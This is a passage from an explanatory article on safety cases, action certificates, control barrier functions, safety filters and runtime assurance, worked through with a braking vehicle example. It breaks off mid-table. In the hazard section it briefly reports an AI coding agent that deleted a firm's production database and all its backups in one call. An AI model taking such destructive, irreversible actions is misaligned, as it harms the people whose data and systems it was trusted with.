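# Safety cases, action certificates and numeric margins in the assurance of autonomous systems

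## What are a safety case, a certificate and a margin?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers of driverless vehicles now write them too. A certificate, in the mathematical sense, is an object that anyone can check to confirm that a stated condition holds. The control software of a vehicle, aircraft or robot can compute a certificate for an action it is about to take, as can the software around an AI agent that acts through tools such as a database or payment system. Many certificates include a number called the margin, which is the amount by which the condition holds.

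Safety engineers write safety cases for people who must decide whether to allow a system into service and may take months to do so. Control theorists and computer scientists design certificates for a machine to check, sometimes many times a second. Safety cases and certificates are used together when a developer offers a margin as evidence that a system is safe.

### A vehicle, an obstacle and 3 metres

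A vehicle drives itself along a straight road at 10 m/s, which is 36 km/h. Its sensors report an obstacle 18 m ahead. The vehicle needs 0.5 s to react, and in that time it covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m at full speed. Then it brakes. Its designers assume that the brakes take 5 m/s off the speed every second (a deceleration of 5 m/s²), so the vehicle needs 2 s to stop, at an average speed of 5 m/s, and covers another 10 m. With v for the speed, t for the reaction time and a for the assumed braking:

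stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a) = 5 + 10 = 15 m

The constraint, or condition the vehicle must keep, is that the gap to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance. The gap is 18 m and the stopping distance is 15 m, so the constraint holds with a margin of 18 − 15 = 3 m. By the formula, the vehicle would stop just touching the obstacle if the margin were zero, and would collide with it if the margin were negative.

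A margin has the same units as its constraint. If a purchasing agent has €500 left to spend and proposes a €380 order, the margin is €120.

### Hazard, risk, operating domain and safety property

Safety engineers use "hazard" to mean a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions of its environment, whereas in everyday speech the hazard is the obstacle. A vehicle is in a hazardous state when it has less clear road ahead than it needs to stop. That state leads to harm if the obstacle is a person, but not if it is an empty plastic bag.

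Software agents have the same kind of hazard. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a slide deck from the British assurance consultancy Adelard, cites the founder of the firm PocketOS, who reported that in April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the firm's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call. On the definition above, the hazard was that one call could delete both the database and its backups, and it existed before the agent acted.

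Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes American civil aviation guidance that requires failures with worse consequences to be less probable. A failure that could prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects it to happen even once in the operational life of all aircraft of that type.

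The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which its developer claims safety. For a vehicle, these include the roads, weather and speeds; for a software agent, they include its tools and permissions. The driverless-vehicle industry calls this the "operational design domain". Braking at 5 m/s² is a fair assumption on dry asphalt but a very poor one on ice, so the arithmetic above depends on the domain.

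A safety property is a claim about what the real system does over a whole period of use, for example that the vehicle hits no one during a year of work at a depot. A constraint only compares a few measured or computed quantities, and the check in the example concerns a single moment.

### What goes into a safety case

*A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines a safety case as documented evidence and a valid and convincing argument, built on that evidence, that a system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". Many later definitions echo this one. Because the argument is limited to a given application and environment, a safety case for operating in a depot does not carry over to a motorway.

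They break the case into claims, evidence and the argument that links them, and they ask authors to make the underlying assumptions plain. Context, the remaining part, fixes the scope of a claim. A toy case for the vehicle, invented here, fits on five lines:

- Claim: the vehicle is acceptably safe to carry parcels between the buildings of a depot.
- Context: the depot's own roads, dry surface, daylight, no more than 10 m/s.
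- Argument: the vehicle controls each of the hazards that the safety team identified.
- Assumption: the team identified every credible hazard.
- Evidence: the hazard log, brake tests on the depot's asphalt, records of supervised driving.

In a real safety case, the top claim rests on layers of smaller claims, and the lowest of these rest on evidence. Rushby writes each step as a rule of logic, in which the claim is true if all the premises are true. The premises guarantee the claim in a deductive step but only strongly support it in an inductive one. Most practitioners accept that a safety case contains some inductive steps, because nobody can test every path through a program or list everything that might happen on a road.

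Experts disagree about how much of that uncertainty to tolerate, and where. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) treats inductive safety arguments as normal. The international standard that Stroud quotes defines an assurance case (the broader term, covering any property and not only safety) as one whose argument is sound, meaning that all the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. In 2015, Rushby proposed confining all doubt to the evidence. Reviewers would weigh each item of evidence against a threshold, and every step of reasoning from the evidence would have to be deductive, as in a proof. He admitted that he did not know whether this was feasible in practice. He has since developed the idea with Bloomfield as Assurance 2.0.

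The proposal suits the vehicle well. Any doubt is about the figures 18, 0.5 and 5, or about the step from "the gap is long enough" to "the vehicle is safe", not about the subtraction 18 − 15 = 3.

Bishop and Bloomfield also distinguish arguments by type. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false answer, as in formal proof. A probabilistic argument produces a number, such as a mean time to failure. A qualitative argument relies on evidence only indirectly linked to the claim, such as staff experience. Under this classification, a mathematical certificate is deterministic, and supporting a claim about an accident rate requires a probabilistic argument.

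### Two ways to draw it

Long arguments are hard to review in prose, so engineers draw them as diagrams. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from Adelard.

The reference for GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains. A claim is called a "goal" and drawn as a rectangle. The reasoning that connects a claim to the claims below it is a "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram. A reference to evidence is a "solution", drawn as a circle. Solid-headed arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context and assumptions. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond under a box marks a line of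 argument that the author has not developed.

The five-line example breaks these rules. GSN does not allow an arrow from a strategy directly to evidence, so the author has to put at least one smaller claim between them, perhaps "the vehicle stops before any stationary obstacle on the depot's roads", and place the brake tests under that claim. This rule is useful because it makes the author state what the brake tests are supposed to show.

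Assumptions appear as ovals marked with the letter A. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and one attached to a strategy applies to everything beneath it. In the depot example, the assumption that "the team identified every credible hazard" therefore applies to the entire case, though no evidence supports it. Rushby complains that the notations define context and assumption boxes too loosely, which is a fair worry given how much of a case can depend on one assumption.

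CAE looks much the same on the page. By Rushby's comparison the shapes differ, the arrows point the other way, from evidence up to claim, and authors put more of the weight on a written justification for each step. CAE also offers five standard kinds of step, which Stroud lists. They are easiest to see on the vehicle:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each hazard.
- Substitution moves a claim from one object to an equivalent one, such as from the vehicle on the test track to the next one off the line.
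- Concretion gives a vague claim a precise form: "stops in time" becomes "the gap is at least the stopping distance".
- Calculation or proof works out the result, here 3 m.
- Evidence incorporation ties a measurement to the claim that it supports, as with a brake test and the figure of 5 m/s².

Concretion is the easiest of the five to overlook. A calculation can be correct and still establish something slightly different from the top claim.

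Writing an argument in either notation does not make it true. According to the SCSC standard, GSN records what the author asserts, and readers have to judge whether the support is adequate.

### From checklists to arguments

Early safety law was a list of remedies for past accidents. Rushby gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where in 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Rules like this worked. Britain had 561 boiler explosions in the decade from 1866 and 317 in the decade from 1886. Deaths fell from 636 to 185 over the same period, even though working pressures had risen a good deal.

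A list covers only the accidents people have already had, and it can lead the operator to tick the boxes and stop thinking. In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Disasters added to the pressure for change. An accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive that required hazardous sites to produce a "safety report". In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that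 of other changes after the disaster.

Stroud traces the idea of a safety case to Cullen's report, while Rushby traces it to the British nuclear industry, which was using safety cases for design after the Windscale accident of 1957. They may differ largely because they count different things as safety cases. The early nuclear ones were narratives about a design and its rationale. The explicit argument came in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system and the engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. Even in 1995, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied to extract its argument.

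Checklists are still used, and their record in aviation is strong. The guidelines for airborne software, DO-178C, set out 71 objectives, and Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, though some stemmed from faulty requirements. But that record only supports using checklists for systems similar to past ones. The previous edition of the guidelines let developers use other methods if they gave a rationale, but it didn't explicitly justify its own methods, so anyone proposing a new one had no stated rationale to compare theirs with.

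Self-driving vehicles differ greatly from the old systems, and regulators have changed their approach in response. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). Minutes of the forum's March session, on the site GlobalAutoRegs, describe drafts that rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks.

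### Three things called "certificate"

The word causes trouble because regulators, mathematicians and security engineers all use it.

To a regulator, a certificate is a document in which an authority records that a product meets its rules. When a manufacturer submits a new aircraft type, the American aviation authority decides which regulations and special conditions apply, the manufacturer proposes how to satisfy them, and the authority issues a type certificate at the end of the process. The British MOT certificate for cars is a simpler example. Stroud shows one from April 2026 that records a pass but lists a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp unit as defects to monitor and repair if necessary. The car met the rules on the day of the test, but the driver still has to decide whether to make a long journey on that tyre.

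In mathematics, a certificate is something that makes a statement easy to check. For example, finding out whether 8,051 is prime takes some work by hand, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm that it is not, regardless of who found them or how. The vehicle's calculation is the same sort of certificate. Anyone given the speed, reaction time, braking and gap can redo the calculation and confirm that the constraint holds with 3 m to spare. It is an action certificate because it concerns one proposed action (braking now, in this situation) and is checked before the action is taken.

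Security engineers may use "certificate" to mean a signed record that someone authorised an action. Suppose a software agent asks to delete a database, a manager approves, and the system stores the approval under a digital signature. Others can use the signature to confirm that the approval came from the holder of the manager's key and that nobody has altered the record since. The signature doesn't help them find out whether the deletion is harmless, because the manager may have misread the request.

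From here on, "certificate" means only the mathematical object. "Regulatory approval" means an authority's decision that a product meets its rules, and "authorisation record" means the signed record. An action can have any one of the three without the others. For example, the vehicle can have a valid certificate for its next manoeuvre on a road where no authority has approved it to drive.

### What does "3 m" tell anyone?

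The person who decides whether the vehicle is allowed to work at the depot could be the site manager, an insurer or an official who reviews the safety case. The top claim they consider will read something like the one in Wagner and Carlan's template: "The autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in the considered operational design domain". The vehicle can produce a figure such as 3 m every time it checks an action, giving thousands of figures a day, all of them positive.

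A margin of 3 m is relevant to whether the vehicle is safe, since a vehicle that kept computing −3 m and drove on regardless would be worrying. But the margin is a length calculated for one moment from one sensor reading and two assumed numbers, while the safety claim covers every person who will cross the depot's roads for as long as the vehicle works there.

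## How is a single action certified as safe?

A positive margin shows only that the vehicle satisfies the constraint at the moment it computes the margin. Control engineers extend this guarantee to later moments by choosing a constraint such that a vehicle that satisfies it now always has some action that will satisfy it again at the next check. If the vehicle takes such an action every time, the constraint holds for as long as the vehicle runs. The method grew out of the simpler problem of proving that a system with fixed behaviour never reaches an unsafe state.

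### Barrier certificates

In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed a way to prove this without computing which states the system can reach. A state is the set of quantities that determine what a system does next; for the vehicle, these are its gap and its speed. Most earlier methods computed all the reachable states, at least approximately, and then checked that none of them was unsafe. Computing them is difficult when the system is nonlinear and subject to uncertain disturbances.

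A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every state in which the system may start.
- B never increases as the system moves, whatever the disturbances do within their assumed limits.

If the state x changes at the rate f(x, d) under a disturbance d, the last condition in symbols is (∂B/∂x) · f(x, d) ≤ 0.

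If a trajectory led from a starting state to an unsafe one, B would be at most zero at the beginning and above zero at the end, so it would have to increase somewhere in between. The last condition rules that out, so no such trajectory exists.

Suppose the vehicle brakes steadily at 5 m/s² until it stops. Let B be the stopping distance minus the gap, which is the margin with its sign reversed. A state is unsafe if the gap is negative, meaning the vehicle has hit the obstacle, and B is then positive because a stopping distance is never negative. At the start, B is 15 − 18 = −3. At speed v, the gap shrinks by v metres per second and the stopping distance shrinks by v + 2.5 metres per second, so B falls at 2.5 m/s until the vehicle stops. The extra 2.5 arises because the formula still includes half a second of reaction time, although the brakes are already on. All three conditions hold, so the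 vehicle never hits the obstacle. The same argument covers every other starting state in which the gap is at least the stopping distance.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also stated a looser version, in which B only has to be non-increasing at states where B is exactly zero. This admits more functions, but as worded it can certify an unsafe system. Suppose a point moves to the right along a line at 1 m/s, starting at x = −1, and the unsafe state is x = 1. Let B = x³, which is −1 at the start and 1 at the unsafe state. B is zero only at x = 0, where the curve x³ is flat, so B is not increasing at that instant and the condition holds. The point still reaches x = 1 two seconds after it starts. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring B to be strictly decreasing wherever it is zero.

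The 2004 paper also covers hybrid systems, which switch between modes, as a vehicle does between cruising and braking. Each mode has its own function, and an extra condition ensures that no switch can turn a non-positive value into a positive one.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved that every safe system has a barrier certificate, under some technical conditions. They illustrate the idea with a toy system of four states, in which state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to both 3 and 4. The system starts in state 1, and state 4 is unsafe. A certificate is a function B that is higher at state 4 than at state 1 and never increases along a transition. No such function exists here, because the system can go from 1 to 2 to 4. If the transition between 2 and 4 is reversed, setting B to 1 at state 4 and 0 everywhere else gives a certificate.

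In practice, engineers search only among functions of a convenient form, such as polynomials of limited degree. A failed search therefore does not show that the system is unsafe (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013, *Barrier Certificates Revisited*).

### Control barrier functions

A vehicle with a planner chooses a new action at every step. Barrier certificates describe systems whose behaviour is already fixed, so control barrier functions are used to handle this choice. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of the field, defines safety as never leaving a given set of states, a property called forward invariance. The function is now written h and, by convention, has the opposite sign to B, so it is zero or positive on the permitted set and negative outside it.

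Most controllers act in steps, and *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the definition for that case. A function h qualifies if, at every state in the permitted set, the system has at least one available action that leads to a next state with

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(state), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

The number γ is the largest fraction of h that the system may use up in one step. If γ is 0.1, at least nine tenths of h must remain.

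The proof that the system never leaves the permitted set is by induction, and *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) writes it out. Let h₀ be the value at the start, which is zero or more. After one step, h is at least (1 − γ) × h₀. After two steps it is at least (1 − γ)² × h₀, and after k steps

h after k steps ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏ × h₀

Since 1 − γ is never negative, the right-hand side is nonnegative for every k. With h₀ = 3 m and γ = 0.1, the guaranteed value is 1.05 m after ten steps and under 2 cm after fifty.

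If the system starts outside the permitted set, meeting the same condition at every step brings it back towards the set. With γ = 0.1 and h = −1, for example, the next value of h must be at least −0.9, the one after that at least −0.81, and so on.

### The vehicle's next tenth of a second

The vehicle's margin h is the gap minus the stopping distance, so at 10 m/s, h = 18 − 15 = 3 m. If the software checks an action every 0.1 s, with γ = 0.1, then h at the next check must be at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 m.

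If the vehicle holds its speed, it covers 1 m in the step. The gap falls to 17 m, the stopping distance stays at 15 m, and h falls to 2.0, so the action fails the check. If the vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² instead, its speed falls to 9.7 m/s and it covers 0.985 m, which leaves a gap of 17.015 m. The new stopping distance is 9.7 × 0.5 + 9.7² / 10 = 14.259 m, so h is about 2.76 and the action passes.

| Proposed braking | Next speed | Next gap | Next stopping distance | Next h | Result |
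|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 m/s | 17.000 m | 15.000 m | 2.00 m | refused |
| 2 m/s² | 9.8 m/s | 17.010 m | 14.504 m | 2.51 m | refused |
| 3 m/s² | 9.7 m/s | 17.015 m | 14.259 m | 2.76 m | allowed |
| 5 m/s² | 9.5 m/s | 17.025 m | 13.775 m | 3.25 m | allowed |

These figures treat a brake command as taking effect at once, and keep the half-second of reaction time inside h as a reserve.

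The third row, together with the current gap and speed, is an action certificate for braking at 3 m/s².

The check rejects holding speed because h would fall by a third in one step, even though the vehicle would not have collided in that tenth of a second. With γ = 1, the condition is only that the next h is zero or more, so the vehicle could hold its speed for three more steps while h fell from 3 to 2, 1 and 0. It would then have to brake at about 4 m/s² in the next step. With γ = 0.1, it starts braking immediately at about 2.8 m/s² and never needs to brake as hard as 4 m/s². *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats γ as adjustable between a permissive check and early, damped intervention. The invariance proof holds at every setting.

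### A permitted action must always exist

The induction assumes that the vehicle takes a permitted action at every step. The definition therefore requires every state in the permitted set to have at least one permitted action. This requirement takes the most work to establish.

For the vehicle, full braking always passes the check. Braking at 5 m/s² for a 0.1 s step raises h by exactly 0.25 m at any speed of 0.5 m/s or more, because the speed terms in the formula cancel out. Below 0.5 m/s, the vehicle stops within the step and h rises by a little less. The check requires an action to keep at least nine tenths of h, so the vehicle has at least one action that passes from every state in the permitted set.

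Using the gap alone as h would fail this test. A vehicle 1 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s would have h = 1, well above zero, but even full braking would leave it 2.5 cm from the obstacle after one step and still moving at 9.5 m/s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the constraint now, from the safe set, which contains only those from which the controller can go on satisfying it for ever. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not yet hit the wall, but outside the safe set because it is going to. Subtracting the stopping distance from the gap confines h ≥ 0 to states in the safe set.

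The guarantee also depends on the brakes. If the vehicle could brake at only 2 m/s², the highest next h in the table would be 2.51, so no available action would reach 2.7, even though h is currently 3. Then h would not be a control barrier function for that vehicle, and the designers would have to recompute the stopping distance for the weaker brakes.

### The safety filter

Refusing an action leaves open what the vehicle should do instead. A safety filter answers this with an optimisation: out of all the actions that pass the check, it picks the one closest to what the planner asked for. With u for the action,

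choose u to minimise |u − u planned|², subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(state)

The filter leaves the planner's action unchanged if it passes, and otherwise replaces it with the closest permitted action. In the running example, if the planner proposes holding speed, the filter selects the gentlest braking that passes. Braking at b m/s² makes the next h equal to 2 + 0.255b − 0.001b², which reaches the required 2.7 at b ≈ 2.78 m/s².

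The filter has to solve this problem many times a second, so the problem must be quick to solve. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the usual continuous-time condition, that h may not fall faster than α × h for some constant α. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, h changes at 2.5b − 10 metres per second. With α at 1 per second, which roughly matches γ = 0.1 over 0.1 s, the condition becomes 2.5b − 10 ≥ −3, or b ≥ 2.8. The braking b appears only to the first power. Minimising a squared distance under conditions of this form is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

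*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that the discrete-time problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but may not be the best overall. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, met this difficulty when steering a simulated two-legged robot among moving obstacles, and they identified conditions under which the problem takes a quadratic form that is easier to solve. The vehicle's small b² term is harmless because more braking always increases h over the range of the brakes.

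Real systems have several constraints, and these can conflict. Suppose a lorry is following the vehicle closely, and a second constraint limits braking to 2 m/s² so that the vehicle isn't hit from behind. The vehicle can satisfy either constraint alone, but no action satisfies both. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study such conflicts in linear systems with constraints of a simple form. They work out in advance the region of states in which a permitted action exists, and identify conflicts that no choice of tuning constant can remove. They also give a linear programme that certifies a whole region as free of such conflicts. Most vehicles and robots are not linear, so their designers still have to check for conflicts case by case or give the system a fallback.

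### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a design that combines the check, the fallback and the planner. The part that does the main job may be too complex to verify, so engineers surround it with simpler parts they can verify. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and co-workers named in 1998. In 2001 Sha described it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

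The aviation industry has a standard for this, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which its authors wrote mainly with drones in mind. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, describe the parts:

- The complex function proposes actions. Nobody has assured it to the usual standard; it might be a neural network or a bought-in autopilot.
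- The input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the other parts use it.
- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, or the complex function itself, for misbehaviour.
- The switch hands control to a recovery function when the monitor commands it.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state, possibly with worse performance.

Every part except the complex function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. For example, if an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the strictest level. The designers must also show that, in every condition in which the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. They either fill any gaps they find or forbid operation in those conditions. This coverage requirement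 is the engineering counterpart of the rule that a permitted action must always exist.

In a Simplex design, the recovery function takes over completely, so the vehicle in the example would brake at its full 5 m/s². A filter of the kind described above would adjust the command to 2.78 m/s². The filter disturbs the journey less, but it has to solve an optimisation problem correctly and on time, whereas the Simplex design needs only one well-tested manoeuvre.

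Barrier certificates can also determine when to switch from a complex controller to a simple one. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* uses them to define the region from which the simple controller can always recover. At each step, the switching logic computes which states the complex controller might reach before the next decision. If any of them lies outside the region, the simple controller takes over. The paper tests this on a water tank pump and on a car that stops at stop signs.

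### Ground collision avoidance

The best-known runtime assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which protects fighter pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness above the Arizona desert during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system, which had been on the jets for less than two years, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

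The pilot was the complex function here, and the roll and pull-up were the recovery function. Ground collision avoidance is the first worked example in ASTM's standard, which allows a human in either role.

*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what was considered the system's fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog. These are strong individual cases, since an unconscious pilot cannot pull out of a steep dive. But the count comes from the manufacturer and includes only successes. Estimating the system's reliability would also require the flying hours, the number of unnecessary pull-ups and any crashes it failed to prevent. The record also covers just one recovery manoeuvre and one obstacle, the ground, whose position the designers know well in advance.

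### Why checking is easier than verifying the controller

To verify a planner directly, an engineer has to show that it chooses a safe action in every state it might meet. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) estimates that doing this by testing would take hundreds of billions of hours for a neural flight controller, and says that methods for proving properties of such networks directly are still immature. A filter only has to check one proposed action in one state. The vehicle's check takes a few multiplications and is the same whether the proposal comes from a neural network, a human or a random number generator.

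Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification doesn't get harder as the planner grows more complex, and that the developer needn't repeat it after each change to the planner. ASTM lists similar advantages, including the ability to use commercial components whose source code only the supplier has seen.

George Necula worked out this division of labour for software in the late 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. It is difficult to analyse an arbitrary program from a stranger and establish that it will not, for example, write to memory that belongs to other programs. In Necula's scheme, the sender attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules. The recipient runs a small proof checker and refuses the program if the proof fails. Finding the proof may be hard, but the sender does that part, and the recipient has to trust only the checker and the rules. If someone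 alters the program on the way, the recipient refuses it unless the proof still holds for the altered version, in which case that version also obeys the rules.

In a safety filter, the planner corresponds to the untrusted sender, and the check on h corresponds to the proof checker. The check on h gives a weaker guarantee, though, because it applies to a model of the brakes and the road, and the real ones may behave differently. A proof about a program applies to the program as it runs because a computer's instructions have precise definitions.

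The quick runtime check is useful only if h is a valid control barrier function. Validity depends on every state in the permitted set, and someone has to prove it before the vehicle is deployed. Prajna and Jadbabaie acknowledged that finding a barrier certificate is not easy in general, and that even confirming that a given function meets the conditions is hard.

When polynomials describe a system, a computer can try to prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1², which is never negative because squares are never negative. The squares serve as a certificate because anyone can multiply them out and check the result. The computer finds them by semidefinite programming, a form of numerical optimisation. If the degree of the polynomials is fixed, the amount of computation grows only moderately with the number of quantities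 in the state. Rounding errors can make the proof slightly wrong, so Dai and colleagues add an exact symbolic check at the end.

Rowanhill and colleagues list what else a reviewer would want to see for a filter on a military aircraft. The list includes evidence that the constraint is the right one, that the models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as wind are good enough, that the designers know the control delays, and that the filter can satisfy all its barrier functions at once. Even then, the argument covers only the hazards that the enforced constraints rule out. Verifying the filter is less work than verifying the neural network, but still a substantial project.

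### Neural certificates

An engineer can write h in one line for a vehicle on a straight road. For a legged robot or a power grid, there may be no known formula that is suitable, so researchers now train neural networks to generate a candidate.

A certificate's conditions must hold at every state, so a network that fits its training examples is not yet a certificate. Edwards and colleagues use neural networks to propose both the controller and the certificate, and a separate program, an SMT solver, to search for any state at which a condition fails. In methods of this type, the solver's counterexample is added to the training data and the network is retrained. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, the result is a proof, since a sound solver reports this only when it is true. As in Necula's arrangement, the proofs come from an untrusted source, here a network. The weakness of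 this approach is that the solver's work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Another approach is to test the conditions at a finite number of states and account for the rest with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function can change from one state to the next. Suppose a condition holds with a margin of 0.3 at one tested state, and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The condition then holds everywhere within 0.15 of that state. With enough tested states, these neighbourhoods cover the whole permitted set. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this approach. Its method certifies a somewhat smaller set than the original, and that smaller set is empty if the tolerance in the check is too loose.

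The larger problem is the number of tests. A grid with 100 values for each quantity has 10,000 points for gap and speed, but 10²⁰ for a state with ten quantities. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, avoid this growth for monotone systems, in which a larger state now never leads to a smaller one later. Road traffic is an example, because more cars in a network now never means fewer cars later. They also assume that if a state is unsafe, every larger state is unsafe too.

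In the vehicle example, a smaller gap to the obstacle is worse, and so is a higher speed. Testing the worst corner, 17 m at 10 m/s, where h is 2, is therefore enough to show that the gap is at least the stopping distance for every gap between 17 and 18 m and every speed between 9 and 10 m/s. Alavi and colleagues build the same ordering into the neural network, so a check at selected points covers a whole cell of states. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of state variables. They report certificates for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. At those sizes, the methods they compared against ran out of memory or failed to converge. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to systems built from connected parts.

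The result is impressive in scale, but the certificate is formally valid only if the training procedure finishes successfully; a run that doesn't finish is inconclusive. The method also learns about the system only by querying a simulator and assumes monotone behaviour, so its guarantees for a real road network depend on the simulator's accuracy and on that assumption being true.

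## What does the number in a margin measure?

The vehicle's margin of 3 m is the distance that would remain between it and the obstacle after it stopped. An engineer could define other margins for the same moment by asking how much one quantity could change, with the others fixed, before the constraint failed.

| Quantity | Value now | Value at which the constraint fails | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
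| Gap | 18 m | 15 m | 3 m |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 0.3 s |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 11.15 m/s | 1.15 m/s |
| Braking | 5 m/s² | 3.85 m/s² | 1.15 m/s² |

The vehicle's margin is 60% of its current reaction time but only 11% of its current speed. All four margins are correct. A designer worried about a slow computer needs the second row, and one worried about worn brakes needs the last.

Margins in seconds can also measure different things. Time to collision, a common measure in road safety, is the time left until the crash if the vehicle never brakes. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 18 / 10 = 1.8 s. The 0.3 s in the table is the time left until the vehicle can no longer stop short of the obstacle.

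### The value of a barrier function

The vehicle's control barrier function h is the gap minus the stopping distance, so it is a length, though the theory doesn't require it to be. Only the sign of h separates permitted states from forbidden ones, and h³ always has the same sign as h. A filter built on h³ therefore permits the same states, but h³ is 27 cubic metres where h is 3 metres, and 0.125 cubic metres where h is 0.5 metres.

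The choice also affects which actions pass. With γ = 0.1, the next value of h³ must be at least 0.9 × 27 = 24.3, so the next h must be at least 2.90 m instead of 2.7 m. The filter would reject braking at 3 m/s² and require about 3.6 m/s². To restore the original behaviour, the designer would have to raise γ to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. A reviewer can't interpret either the barrier value or γ without the formula for h.

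One solution is to measure the distance from the current state to the nearest forbidden state. This distance is the same for h and h³ because they forbid the same states. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) define a signed version of this distance, positive inside the permitted set and negative outside it. They use Euclidean distance but note that any other metric would work.

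The margin depends on the metric used to measure distance between states. With the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second, the nearest forbidden state is a gap of about 17.6 m at 11.0 m/s, at a Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the present state. If the engineer records speed in km/h instead, a different forbidden state is nearest, and the distance is 2.45. Neither distance has a physical unit, since each combines a length with a speed.

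### The robustness of a temporal-logic formula

Signal temporal logic extends margins from single moments to whole runs. It is a language for writing requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "the speed stays below 120 for the next 30 seconds". The robustness of a formula is a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run breaks it. The rules for computing it, which *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still calls standard, use little more than minimum and maximum:

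- "Gap > 5 m" has the robustness gap − 5 at the moment in question.
- "Not A" has the robustness of A with its sign reversed.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two robustness values.
- "A or B" has the larger.
- "Always A", over some interval, has the smallest value that A takes in the interval.
- "Eventually A" has the largest.

Suppose the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² from the start. The depot requires that, over the next 2 s, the vehicle always stays more than 5 m from the obstacle and eventually slows to below 1 m/s.

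| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Gap − 5 | 1 − speed |
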